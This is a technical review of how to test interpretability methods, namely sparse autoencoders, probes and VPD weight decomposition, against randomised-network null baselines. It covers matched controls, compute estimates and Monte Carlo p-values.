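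Some researchers objected that the explanation scores reflect the scoring method more than the autoencoders. In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that random networks score well because many of their latents respond to a single token. A language model can easily write and check the explanation "active on this token". The commenter noted that the example latents in the paper's appendix fit this description. The nine examples from randomised models do respond to single tokens or word fragments, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks".

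Some latents score well even though their explanations look wrong. One latent from a resampled model responds to the fragment "cou" in words such as "couple", which the language model explained as "polite expressions of gratitude". None of the five listed examples expresses gratitude, yet the score is 0.946. The judge may be able to identify the correctly marked examples with little help from the explanation, because they all have the same token marked.

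Another commenter was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Heap and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that autoencoders may capture more in trained transformers than in random ones and that their criticism concerns average scores. The two sides therefore disagree more about how surprising the result is than about what autoencoders find.

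Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already run an experiment of this kind in *Towards Monosemanticity*, training an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token latents, for tokens such as "span" and "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for this second group. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. However, an automated score based on correlations separated the trained and random models less clearly than reading the latents did.

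Board games provide a clearer contrast. In a 2024 study cited by Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. They scored how well the latents captured the state of the board. Autoencoders on the trained models did much better than those on randomly initialised ones. A single move doesn't determine where the other pieces are, so a network has to infer the board state from the whole sequence. A latent that responds to one token is of little use for this, even if it is easy to explain.

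These results are compatible with the Pythia study. Random networks do well on measurements for which token identity is enough, and badly on measurements that require the network to combine information from several tokens.

### How random weights preserve structure

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why the activations of a random network split into readable parts. One is that the inputs already have this structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder can find the same features in the output whether W is trained or random.

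The other possibility is that random layers add sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. As expected, autoencoders could reconstruct the artificial data with far fewer active latents than the noise. The gap was much smaller after both had passed through a small random network. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were noise.

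The second effect also appeared with word vectors and with Pythia's own embeddings, which became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains more of the Pythia results. Either effect alone makes a sparse result ambiguous, since sparsity can come from the text or from the architecture.

### What embeddings supply in three probing experiments

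Three probing experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* show that the embeddings' contribution to the information probes find varies by task. Each experiment compared a trained model with 100 randomised ones. BERT's sentiment probes did no better than those on random networks at any layer, its part-of-speech probes did better only in the middle layers, and Pythia-160m's probes for place coordinates did better in the final layers.

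**Sentiment.** The experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. The probe can do this from random embeddings. If each word w has a random vector e_w, the average for a sentence of n words is (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. A linear probe with weights a turns this into

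(a·e₁ + a·e₂ + … + a·eₙ)/n,

which is just an average of one score per word. Training the probe can make the score positive for "superb" and negative for "awful". The vectors don't need to contain any knowledge of English, as long as each word has the same vector every time.

The trained BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers but did not become statistically significant. These layers may contain some learned information about sentiment, but better-than-chance probe accuracy is not enough to establish that.

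**Parts of speech.** The probe had to label every token in 500 sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Many words nearly always have the same label, so a probe can do well by learning one label per word. Context matters for words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb. The paper cautions that the layers outside the middle still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, although the random networks do too.

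**Place coordinates.** The null networks kept the trained embeddings. Consistent random vectors would probably help the probe much less here than with sentiment, because it is tested on places absent from its training data. The embeddings' R² of 0.45 therefore mostly reflects geography that Pythia learned, and it would have counted towards the trained model's advantage if the null had used random embeddings.

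In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. This figure is so large partly because the 100 random networks had very similar scores. The paper describes the improvement in the probes as slight. A report should therefore give the gap in the original units as well as in standard deviations.

The paper describes the underlying mistake this way: researchers sometimes report a probe's result as evidence that the network computes some information, when the probe only measures whether that information is available in the activations. The paper suggests testing a property that a linear probe can't read from the tokens, and the state of a chessboard is a good candidate.

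### Randomising the method

All of these nulls randomise the network. Another kind of null leaves the network unchanged and randomises the method, which tests whether a measurement depends on what the method learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. One version froze the directions of the latents, another froze the weights that determine when each latent activates, and a third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. Their main results were:

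| Measurement | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version isn't completely random, because training can change up to 36% of the squared length while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. The small gaps are still a problem for anyone who takes these measurements as evidence that an autoencoder found the network's real features.

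Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while recovering almost none of its true features. They tested several types on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, one popular type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type recovered only 43%, and the other three recovered 7–9%.

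Similarity between runs, which Bushnaq and colleagues also measured by finding the best matches, needs a different null. The best match among N random directions in d dimensions has a cosine similarity of very roughly √(2 ln N / d), which rises with more candidates and falls with more dimensions. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore compared autoencoders with random directions. On a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic, the similarity eventually reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. When the reconstruction loss levelled off, by epoch 20, the trained autoencoders still seemed no more reproducible than random directions, but their similarity went on rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

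Agreement between runs can be low even on trained networks. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B. When agreement on a trained network is this low, agreement on a randomised one has less room to be lower.

A measurement can also be too noisy to separate trained networks from randomised ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin recomputed the measurements in SAEBench, a standard test suite, on the same autoencoder with different seeds, and checked them against artificial autoencoders with known features. Two measurements, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks, and Chanin recommends against using them. Others were noisier than expected. Before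 comparing a trained network with null draws, researchers should repeat the measurement on one fixed decomposition to see how much it varies.

### What carries over to weight decomposition

One commenter in the online discussion welcomed the move from autoencoders to weight-based methods. Weight decomposition may be better at separating trained networks from randomised ones, because its parts have to add up to the weights, a constraint autoencoders don't have. The autoencoder for Pythia-6.9b has about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, so it can easily give each token its own latent.

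Suppose each token enters a weight matrix W as a unit vector e, and these vectors are orthogonal. If there are as many tokens as dimensions, W is exactly the sum of the rank-one matrices (We)eᵀ, one for each token. Each token activates only its own matrix, which gives the correct output by itself. As in the earlier two-by-two example, this works for any W, so perfect sparsity and perfectly simple explanations would not be evidence of learning.

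A real vocabulary is too large for W to be split into single-token matrices this way. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 50,277 tokens and 768 dimensions. If the token vectors pointed in random directions, the single-token matrices would sum to about 65 times W (50,277/768). Dividing each matrix by 65 would fix the sum, but a token's own matrix would then supply only about 1/65 of the correct output, and deleting the others would ruin that output. VPD's ablation tests would penalise such a decomposition heavily.

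Random weights probably can't produce single-token parts as freely in VPD as they do in an autoencoder. They might still produce some, since a few hundred common tokens make up a large share of ordinary text and a decomposition could assign parts to those. The calculation applies only to the first layer, where the inputs are still close to the embeddings. Finding out how much sparsity remains requires running VPD on randomised models.

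The measurements themselves carry over more directly than the numbers do. Each of the main ones for a weight decomposition has its own way of looking good on random weights:

| Measurement | How random weights could do well | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation or odd-one-out score | Parts respond to single tokens | The same score on null draws, alongside token entropy |
| L0 | The inputs or the architecture produce sparsity | New decompositions of null draws at equal relative output error |
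| Output after removing unimportant parts | The network's output hardly varies | Distance from its own output, relative to the distance after zeroing the whole layer |
| Similarity between runs | Many candidates in few dimensions | Two runs on the same null draw, and random directions |

Parts that are active on only one token would make the odd-one-out test easy, because four of the five examples would contain that token. Reporting the entropy of each part's activity over tokens would show how much of Cao and colleagues' 62% on that test could come from such parts. For a subcomponent, the natural way to compute this entropy is to weight tokens by the subcomponent's causal importance, where for a latent they would be weighted by its activation.

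The place-coordinate experiment also suggests that null draws for VPD could give very different results depending on whether they keep or resample the trained embedding table.

A more demanding test would use a task like chess. Researchers could decompose a trained board-game model and several randomised copies, then check how well the subcomponents' causal importances predict which piece is on each square. They would still need to compare these predictions with ones made directly from the list of moves, because a flexible enough probe could work out the board by itself. With a simple probe, a large gap between the trained model and the randomised copies would be much harder to attribute to single tokens than a gap in explanation scores.

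## Controls used when weights themselves are decomposed or edited

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on randomised networks several times, but the main papers on parameter decomposition report no such test. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose only trained networks in the VPD paper and its appendices. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which introduces a variant that needs less compute, also decomposes only trained networks. The earlier SPD paper relied mainly on toy models with known mechanisms. The controls in these papers test other things, such as whether VPD beats competing methods or gives similar results when repeated.

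### Early comparisons with shuffled weights

Comparing trained weights with shuffled ones is an older idea than parameter decomposition. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections. They measured how well the graph splits into groups that are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other. Trained networks typically split better than untrained ones. Training also changes the distribution of the weights, so they also compared trained networks with copies that had the same weights in shuffled positions. Trained networks often split better than these copies too, though less consistently.

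In their 2022 post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black matched singular vectors to the words with the nearest embeddings, and many of the resulting lists had a recognisable theme. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so even a random direction can pick out a few related words. The shuffled matrices in the 2023 tuned-lens paper are a suitable control for this kind of claim.

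### Toy models as positive controls

Parameter decomposition papers use toy models to check that a method finds mechanisms known to be there. The targeted variant looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into one catch-all part per matrix. One test used a toy network with 100 input features, each with its own mechanism. Targeting three of the features recovered exactly three mechanisms, which stayed inactive on the other inputs.

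*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* uses a second toy model to test whether a method that minimises the number of active parts finds only one of two mechanisms that do the same job. The researchers trained two attention layers to copy a number and randomly switched off one or the other during training, so that each learned to do the job alone.

They then deleted subcomponents one at a time, both from the full network and from a stripped-down version containing only the active subcomponents. If a deletion does little harm in the full network but clear harm in the stripped-down one, the full network probably contains a backup that the decomposition missed. The test flagged many attention subcomponents in the toy model, as it should. It also flagged some in a language model decomposed on CSS, the code that styles web pages. A comparison with random weights would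 probably not have revealed this problem.

### Transcoders as competitors

Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a network's MLP layers. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. With each method's usual training objective, VPD raised the language model's loss less than either type of transcoder at the same sparsity, for all three ways of counting active parts.

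The usual objectives favour VPD, because it trains on the network's final output and transcoders train to reproduce each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too, and VPD no longer did better in every comparison. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each layer received the original model's activations, as in training. When errors from earlier layers reached later ones, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings.

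This stability is useful, but it doesn't depend on the weights having learned anything. VPD reuses the network's own weights and nonlinear functions, and its training covers many combinations of partly deleted matrices, so it might be just as stable on a random network. Transcoders could also do worse than VPD on random weights, so beating them doesn't show that VPD's subcomponents are learned mechanisms.

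Another comparison tests for feature splitting, in which a larger decomposition replaces one general part with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a large one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But the best match between two VPD runs of the same size averages only 0.48, so many VPD subcomponents may have had no match. The number of living subcomponents stays flat across different capacities, which is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

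VPD's adversarial masks also serve as a control for small circuits. For the prompt "The princess lost", the language model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that still produce this prediction and found six, which gave a probability of 0.895. When they applied adversarial masks to the remaining subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the search included adversarial masks, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability with those masks applied was 0.443. Fitting masks to a single answer can therefore produce a small circuit that leaves out most of the computation, and a similar search might find small circuits in a random network.

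### Agreement between repeated runs

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran each method with five seeds and measured how closely the best-matching parts agreed.

| Parts compared | Similarity between seeds | Similarity for untrained parts |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD input directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual objective | 0.81 | – |
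| Cross-layer transcoders, usual objective | 0.61 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, final-output objective | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, final-output objective | 0.35 | – |

Whole subcomponents score lower than single directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. If both directions have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25. VPD's similarity is about four times the untrained value for single directions and more than twenty times for whole subcomponents, so the choice of measure affects how strong the result looks. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much to rely on these numbers, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

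The targeted variant uses the same kind of null. The researchers decomposed the VPD paper's language model twice on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". As a baseline, they compared the first decomposition with an untrained version of the second. The two trained decompositions agreed with each other far more than the first agreed with the untrained version, especially in their input directions.

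However, a random network might give similar agreement on such a narrow task. The prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so they supply each weight matrix with at most five different input vectors. On five vectors, any matrix behaves exactly like a sum of five rank-one matrices. So 120 subcomponents would be enough to reproduce the outputs of all 24 matrices on these prompts, even with random weights. The targeted decomposition found 77. Training on other text discourages subcomponents that disturb unrelated inputs, so the count on random weights could differ from 120. But the count of 77 is weak evidence of learned simplicity, and the input directions may agree between runs largely because there are so few inputs to fit.

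### Random matrices in the VPD paper

The VPD paper does use random weights to study how much attention heads overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to know whether different heads read from the same directions in the activations. For a head with weights W, they computed M = WᵀW, which describes the directions the head reads from and how strongly. The overlap of heads a and b is

S = tr(MₐM_b) / (‖Mₐ‖·‖M_b‖).

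The overlap between two heads is 1 if they read from the same directions and 0 if they read from entirely separate ones. Random heads also overlap, and for Gaussian weights the expected overlap is about h/(d + h + 1), where d is the number of activation dimensions and h is the width of a head. With d = 768 and h = 128, this is 128/897, or 0.143, and 1,000 simulated pairs gave the same value. An overlap of 0.14 would therefore not be evidence that two heads cooperate.

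Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so Bushnaq and colleagues also simulated a baseline weighted by the activations. In the layer they studied, most heads' reading overlap was close to or slightly below this baseline, and their writing overlap was close to or slightly above it. They describe the evidence as weak.

These differences are small enough that the choice of null could change the conclusion. Under a spectrum-matched null, the expected overlap before weighting by activations is √(rₐr_b)/d, where r = (tr M)²/tr(M²) is roughly the number of directions a head uses. If a few directions dominated both heads, so that r was 40 for each, the expected overlap would be only 0.052. An overlap of 0.10 would then be lower than expected under the Gaussian null but higher than expected under the spectrum-matched one.

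The formula also represents each head by its value matrix alone, but the measured overlaps come from the product of the value and output matrices. If both matrices are random, the expected overlap falls to about 0.125.

### Goodfire's clustering experiment

A mechanism may consist of several subcomponents in different matrices, so researchers sometimes group subcomponents after a decomposition. Goodfire, where several of VPD's developers work, tested ten ways of scoring whether subcomponents belong together. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* used 20 published decompositions (15 from SPD and five from VPD) of toy networks whose parameters could be used to work out the correct groups.

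The two main methods compared were coactivation, which groups subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, and Fisher cosine, which groups them by gradients that describe their effect on the network's output. Mayner predicted in advance that Fisher cosine would perform best.

The table shows two scores. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the final groups match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Pair discrimination is the probability that a pair from the same mechanism scores higher than a pair from different mechanisms, so guessing gives 0.5.

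| Scoring method | Adjusted Rand index | Pair discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation, continuous | 0.9923 | 0.9965 |
| Coactivation, on/off at 0.1 | 0.9758 | 0.9972 |
| Coactivation, on/off at 0.01 | 0.7610 | 0.9824 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.2479 | 0.9417 |
| Tangent-field | 0.2109 | 0.8701 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.0960 | 0.6580 |
| Shuffled null | −0.0009 | 0.5006 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.0119 | 0.4215 |
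| Hellinger | −0.0142 | 0.7112 |
| Identity-G | −0.0213 | 0.4493 |

Contrary to the prediction, Fisher cosine was no better than the shuffled null at recovering the groups, while continuous coactivation recovered them almost perfectly. The null's scores of almost exactly 0 and 0.5 also show that the scoring procedure doesn't inflate the scores of arbitrary groups.

Before the experiment, Mayner set a rule that a coactivation baseline counts only if its pair discrimination is at least 0.60. On a separate benchmark of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, Fisher cosine had an adjusted Rand index of 0.36, against −0.0007 for on/off coactivation. Mayner didn't count this as a win over a functioning baseline because coactivation's pair discrimination was only 0.47.

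Goodfire also tested the grouping methods on the language model from the VPD paper. The correct groups for this model aren't known, so Mayner measured how much its predictions changed when only some of the groups were active. The score is the area under a curve of these changes, and lower is better. Tangent-field scored 0.0129 worse than coactivation, and full K-FAC scored 0.0109 worse. Identity-G, a control that ignores the direction of each subcomponent's effect, scored only 0.0070 worse than coactivation, which was better than both of the more elaborate methods.

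The shuffled null gave no result on the language model. Mayner compared methods only over a range of group sizes that the main methods shared, and the shuffled groups didn't cover this range in any of the 784 test cases. A null for VPD could fail similarly if its reconstruction errors never overlapped with those of the trained network.

The experiment is good evidence that coactivation is a better grouping rule than these alternatives. However, it doesn't show whether the subcomponents are learned, because the shuffled null changes only the grouping and keeps the same networks and decompositions.

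### Matched controls for weight edits

Weight edits need controls because almost any large change to a network's weights alters its behaviour. *DV-Lens* (2026), described earlier, compares its edits to selected columns with equally large edits to randomly chosen columns of similar norm. The selected edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. Edit size and column norm therefore can't explain most of the success, although each experimental cell has only one random draw, from a fixed seed.

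An October 2026 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, uses magnitude-binned random pruning as a control. Researchers sort weights into bins by absolute value, then prune (set to zero) as many random weights from each bin as the tested method did. For example, if the method prunes 100 weights with absolute values between 0.05 and 0.06, the control prunes 100 random weights from that range. Unmatched random pruning would remove mostly small weights, which usually matter less. Researchers should also bin each matrix separately, because otherwise the control may remove weights from different layers than the method does.

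Bushnaq and colleagues edited their language model by changing a single VPD subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They replaced its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon with an "o", as in a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the VPD edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a task that suited VPD.

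LoRA is a strong competitor, but it isn't a null baseline. A matched control would give the same new output direction to random subcomponents with about the same norm and activation frequency as the emoticon subcomponent. The control edit should make "o" more likely wherever those random subcomponents are active, so comparing it with the original edit would show how much of the original's precision comes from choosing the emoticon subcomponent.

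*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports an edit to a 12-layer model that swapped the output directions of subcomponents specific to "numpy" and "pandas". The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on other text barely changed. The researchers chose two pairs of subcomponents in advance and tried no others, which makes a lucky find less likely. A random edit is unlikely to exchange the two completions with so little effect on other text, so the lack of a matched random control matters less than it would for a simple deletion.

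### What a null for VPD would resample

A norm-preserving null for VPD could replace the 24 decomposed matrices with Gaussian noise rescaled to match the trained norms exactly. A reasonable choice is to match the norm of each MLP matrix as a whole and of each attention matrix head by head. The null network would keep the trained embedding table and normalisation gains, and receive the same text as the trained network.

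The decomposition has to reproduce the null network's output, so researchers should first check how much that output depends on the 24 matrices. If all 24 were zero, each token's embedding would pass straight to the output layer, which uses the same embedding table, and the network would probably tend to predict the token it had just read. A null whose output stays close to this would have a low L0 simply because the matrices barely affect its output.

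One check is to measure K₀, the average KL divergence between a network's normal output and its output with the 24 matrices set to zero. The relative error of a decomposition is then

e = KL(normal output, masked output) / K₀.

K₀ also affects how strong the penalties should be. VPD's training loss adds penalties on active subcomponents to reconstruction errors measured as KL divergences. Suppose K₀ is 8 for the trained network and 0.8 for a null draw. An error of 1% of K₀ then adds ten times less to the null's loss, so the same penalty counts ten times more relative to that error and favours sparser solutions. It is fairer to start the null at a tenth of the original penalty strength and search around that value.

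Even if K₀ is large enough, KL divergence depends on how confident a network's predictions are, so researchers should also report the relative error in the activations just before the output table.

### L0 at equal reconstruction error

A single run gives L0 at only one error, and the null's error will rarely match the trained network's. Decomposing each network at several penalty strengths gives a curve of L0 against error, and the networks should be compared at points with the same error. The numbers below are invented, and penalties are relative to each network's starting value.

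| Penalty | Trained: error | Trained: L0 | Null: error | Null: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3% | 390 | 5% | 420 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 280 | 10% | 260 |
| 1 | 8% | 205 | 20% | 150 |

At equal error, the trained network is sparser than the null. With a penalty of 1, the trained network has 205 active subcomponents and an error of 8%, while the null has 150 and an error of 20%. The null needs 420 subcomponents for an error of 5% and 260 for an error of 10%. On a logarithmic scale, 8% lies about 68% of the way from 5% to 10%, so the null would need roughly 420 × (260/420)^0.68, or 303, subcomponents for an error of 8%.

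If the two curves have no errors in common, researchers should run more penalty strengths instead of extending the curves by guesswork.

The choice of masks for measuring the error also matters, because VPD could easily reach a low reconstruction error without a good decomposition if only the important subcomponents were kept. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer adversarial masks that are optimised from scratch on each batch of text. The null comparison should use these masks too, with the same number of optimisation steps for both networks. The adversarial optimisation might work better on one network than on the other, so the comparison is worth repeating with random masks.

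### Which VPD statistics stay meaningful

Some of VPD's published statistics make sense on a random network and others do not.

| Statistic | Use on a null draw |
|---|---|
| L0 at equal relative error | The main comparison |
| L0 in each layer | Shows whether the architecture alone produces differences between layers |
| Living subcomponents at several capacities | Shows whether the count also stays flat without learning |
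| Similarity between seeds | Meaningful if both runs decompose the same draw |
| Odd-one-out score | Meaningful alongside token entropy |
| Loss on text, training compute recovered | Meaningless, because the null can't predict text |
| Success of the emoticon edit | Meaningless, because the null hasn't learned to complete emoticons |

Layer by layer, the trained model averages 44.6, 18.9, 49.5 and 92.0 active subcomponents. The second layer has the fewest, and it was also low in the count of living subcomponents.

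The design also needs a positive control, following Mayner's rule. Researchers could add a few known rank-one mechanisms to a null draw, each with a clear effect on the output for a particular kind of input, and check that VPD recovers them. They should set the passing threshold in advance, such as a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for most of the added mechanisms. If VPD fails this test, a high L0 on the null draws might only mean that VPD works poorly on noisy weights.

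### What the comparison would cost

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* gives a method for estimating the computation in a decomposition. The main cost of the decomposed network is 2C(d_in + d_out) operations per token for each matrix, where C is its number of subcomponents and d_in and d_out are its input and output dimensions. A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much as a forward pass. Applied to the published VPD settings, the method gives these approximate figures:

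| Part of a training step | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|
| Helper network, forward and backward | 3.3 |
| Decomposed network, one random and three adversarial passes | 3.9 |
| Original network, forward only | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.4 |

A full run processes about 13 billion tokens, so it takes roughly 10²⁰ operations, more than four times the computation needed to train the language model.

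Running ten null draws and the trained network at three penalty strengths each makes 33 runs. These would take about 4,400 hours on one modern GPU sustaining 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, not counting extra searches over the settings. That is about ten times the computing time of Heap and colleagues' final experiments on the Pythia models. It is expensive for a single control but within reach of a well-funded lab.

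A first test could use the targeted variant, which needs less computation. Its CSS decomposition used about 7% of the computation of the full one, so 33 runs of that size would take about 310 hours. On CSS, the trained network had an L0 of 89.6 and 1,638 living subcomponents. Researchers could compare both numbers with those from null draws at equal relative error, though the result would apply only to CSS. The numpy and pandas prompts would need even less computation, but they would test sparsity poorly because five subcomponents per matrix are enough for any weights.

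## Why one random draw is not a baseline

Decomposing null draws takes so much computation that researchers may run only one, but then they can't tell whether that draw is typical. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) provides an example from a related method. Xu looked for the attention heads that language models use to copy earlier text, and tested them by switching them off. As a control, Xu switched off equally many random heads in the same layers. On Pythia-1B, the control with seed 123 scored 36.05%, but eight further seeds averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points. The first draw was about 3.4 standard deviations above the average of the others. On OLMo-1B, the single draw was typical.

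### Five sources of chance

If a trained network scores 0.62 and a randomised one scores 0.60, at least five sources of chance may have affected the gap.

| Source | How to repeat it | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Train the network again from a new seed | How much the result varies between networks trained in the same way |
| Null draw | Randomise the weights again | How much scores vary among networks that learned nothing |
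| Decomposition seed | Decompose the same weights again | How much the method's own randomness matters |
| Data sample | Use different text | How much the result depends on the chosen text |
| AI judge | Ask the judge about the same parts again | Noise in the scoring |

Repeating one of these gives no information about the others. The five VPD runs described earlier, for example, varied only the decomposition seed.

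Null scores usually vary with both the random weights and the decomposition seed. Researchers can separate the two effects by decomposing a few null draws more than once. In a hypothetical example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 across null draws but only 0.01 when the same draw is decomposed repeatedly. The random weights then contribute a standard deviation of √(0.03² − 0.01²), or about 0.028.

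Researchers should decompose the trained network and each null draw by the same procedure. If they run five decompositions of the trained network and keep the best, they should do the same for every null draw. Otherwise they are comparing the best of five runs on the trained network with a single run on each null draw.

### One draw compared with 99

In a hypothetical example where higher scores are better, null scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the trained network scores 0.62.

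About 75% of null draws score below 0.62. A researcher who runs a single draw will therefore probably see the trained network win and may report a success, even though a quarter of random networks do at least as well. The size of the gap is also unreliable:

| Score of the single null draw | Apparent gap |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.07 in favour of the trained network |
| 0.60 | 0.02 in favour of the trained network |
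| 0.65 | 0.03 in favour of the random network |

The true average gap is 0.02, so a random draw that scores 0.55 makes it look 3.5 times as large, and one that scores 0.65 reverses it. Scores at least this extreme occur about 5% of the time on each side. If many groups ran this experiment with one draw each, and only those whose trained network beat the draw published, the average published gap would be about 0.033.

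With 99 draws, about 25 would score 0.62 or higher. It would then be clear that the trained network's score is unremarkable.

### The Monte Carlo test

The Monte Carlo test turns this count into a p-value:

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1),

where B is the number of null draws and b is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. In the example, p is about (1 + 25)/(99 + 1), or 0.26. For a statistic such as L0, where lower values are the evidence of learning, b counts the draws that score at least as low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test for comparing trained networks with randomised ones.

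The p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p is at or below any threshold α is at most α. Suppose the trained network is no different from a null draw. Its score and the B null scores then come from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 19 draws, it has the highest of the 20 scores one time in 20, so p equals 1/20 one time in 20. It ranks first or second two times in 20, and so on. Ties can only make p larger. The argument holds without a large number of draws or Gaussian scores, so the test is valid for any B. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a formal version of this proof for tests that shuffle data.

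*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/B, the share of null draws that beat the trained network, as a p-value produces too many false positives. With one draw, b/B is zero whenever the trained network beats that draw, which happens half the time even if the network learned nothing. At a threshold of α, the false-positive rate of b/B is (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem grows with the number of tests. If researchers tested 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

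### How many draws to run

With B null draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so one draw cannot give less than 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The ten null draws in the earlier compute estimate for VPD could not give a p-value below 0.09. Running 19 null draws and the trained network at three penalty strengths each would take 60 decompositions, or about 8,000 GPU hours by the same estimate. The CSS version would take roughly 560 GPU hours.

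Testing many parts of a network separately takes more draws. If researchers tested each of VPD's 24 matrices with a Bonferroni correction, a p-value would have to be at most 0.05/24 to be significant, which requires at least 479 draws. A single statistic chosen in advance, such as the total L0, needs no correction.

*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) points out that adding draws doesn't always make the test more likely to detect a real difference. With 19 draws, p is 0.05 or less only if no draw beats the trained network. The same condition applies with 38 draws, but it is harder to meet because there are more draws. With 39, one draw may beat the network. If each null draw has a 2% chance of beating the trained network, the chance of reaching 0.05 is 68% with 19 draws, 46% with 38 and 82% with 39. Numbers such as 19, 39, 59 and 99 are therefore good choices.

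Other fields use many more draws when each draw takes little compute. Bertamini and colleagues mention reservoir studies with 500 and 1,000 null networks, where each new network needs only a new linear readout.

### What a few draws reveal about the spread

Researchers with few draws often report the gap in standard deviations instead of a p-value. For roughly Gaussian scores, the standard deviation estimated from B draws has a relative error of about 1/√(2(B − 1)), which is 35% for five draws, 16% for 20, and 7% for 99.

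In the example, the true standard deviation is 0.03. An estimate from five draws would fall between about 0.010 and 0.050 in 95% of cases. Even if the researcher knew the null mean exactly, the gap of 0.02 could appear to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9 standard deviations.

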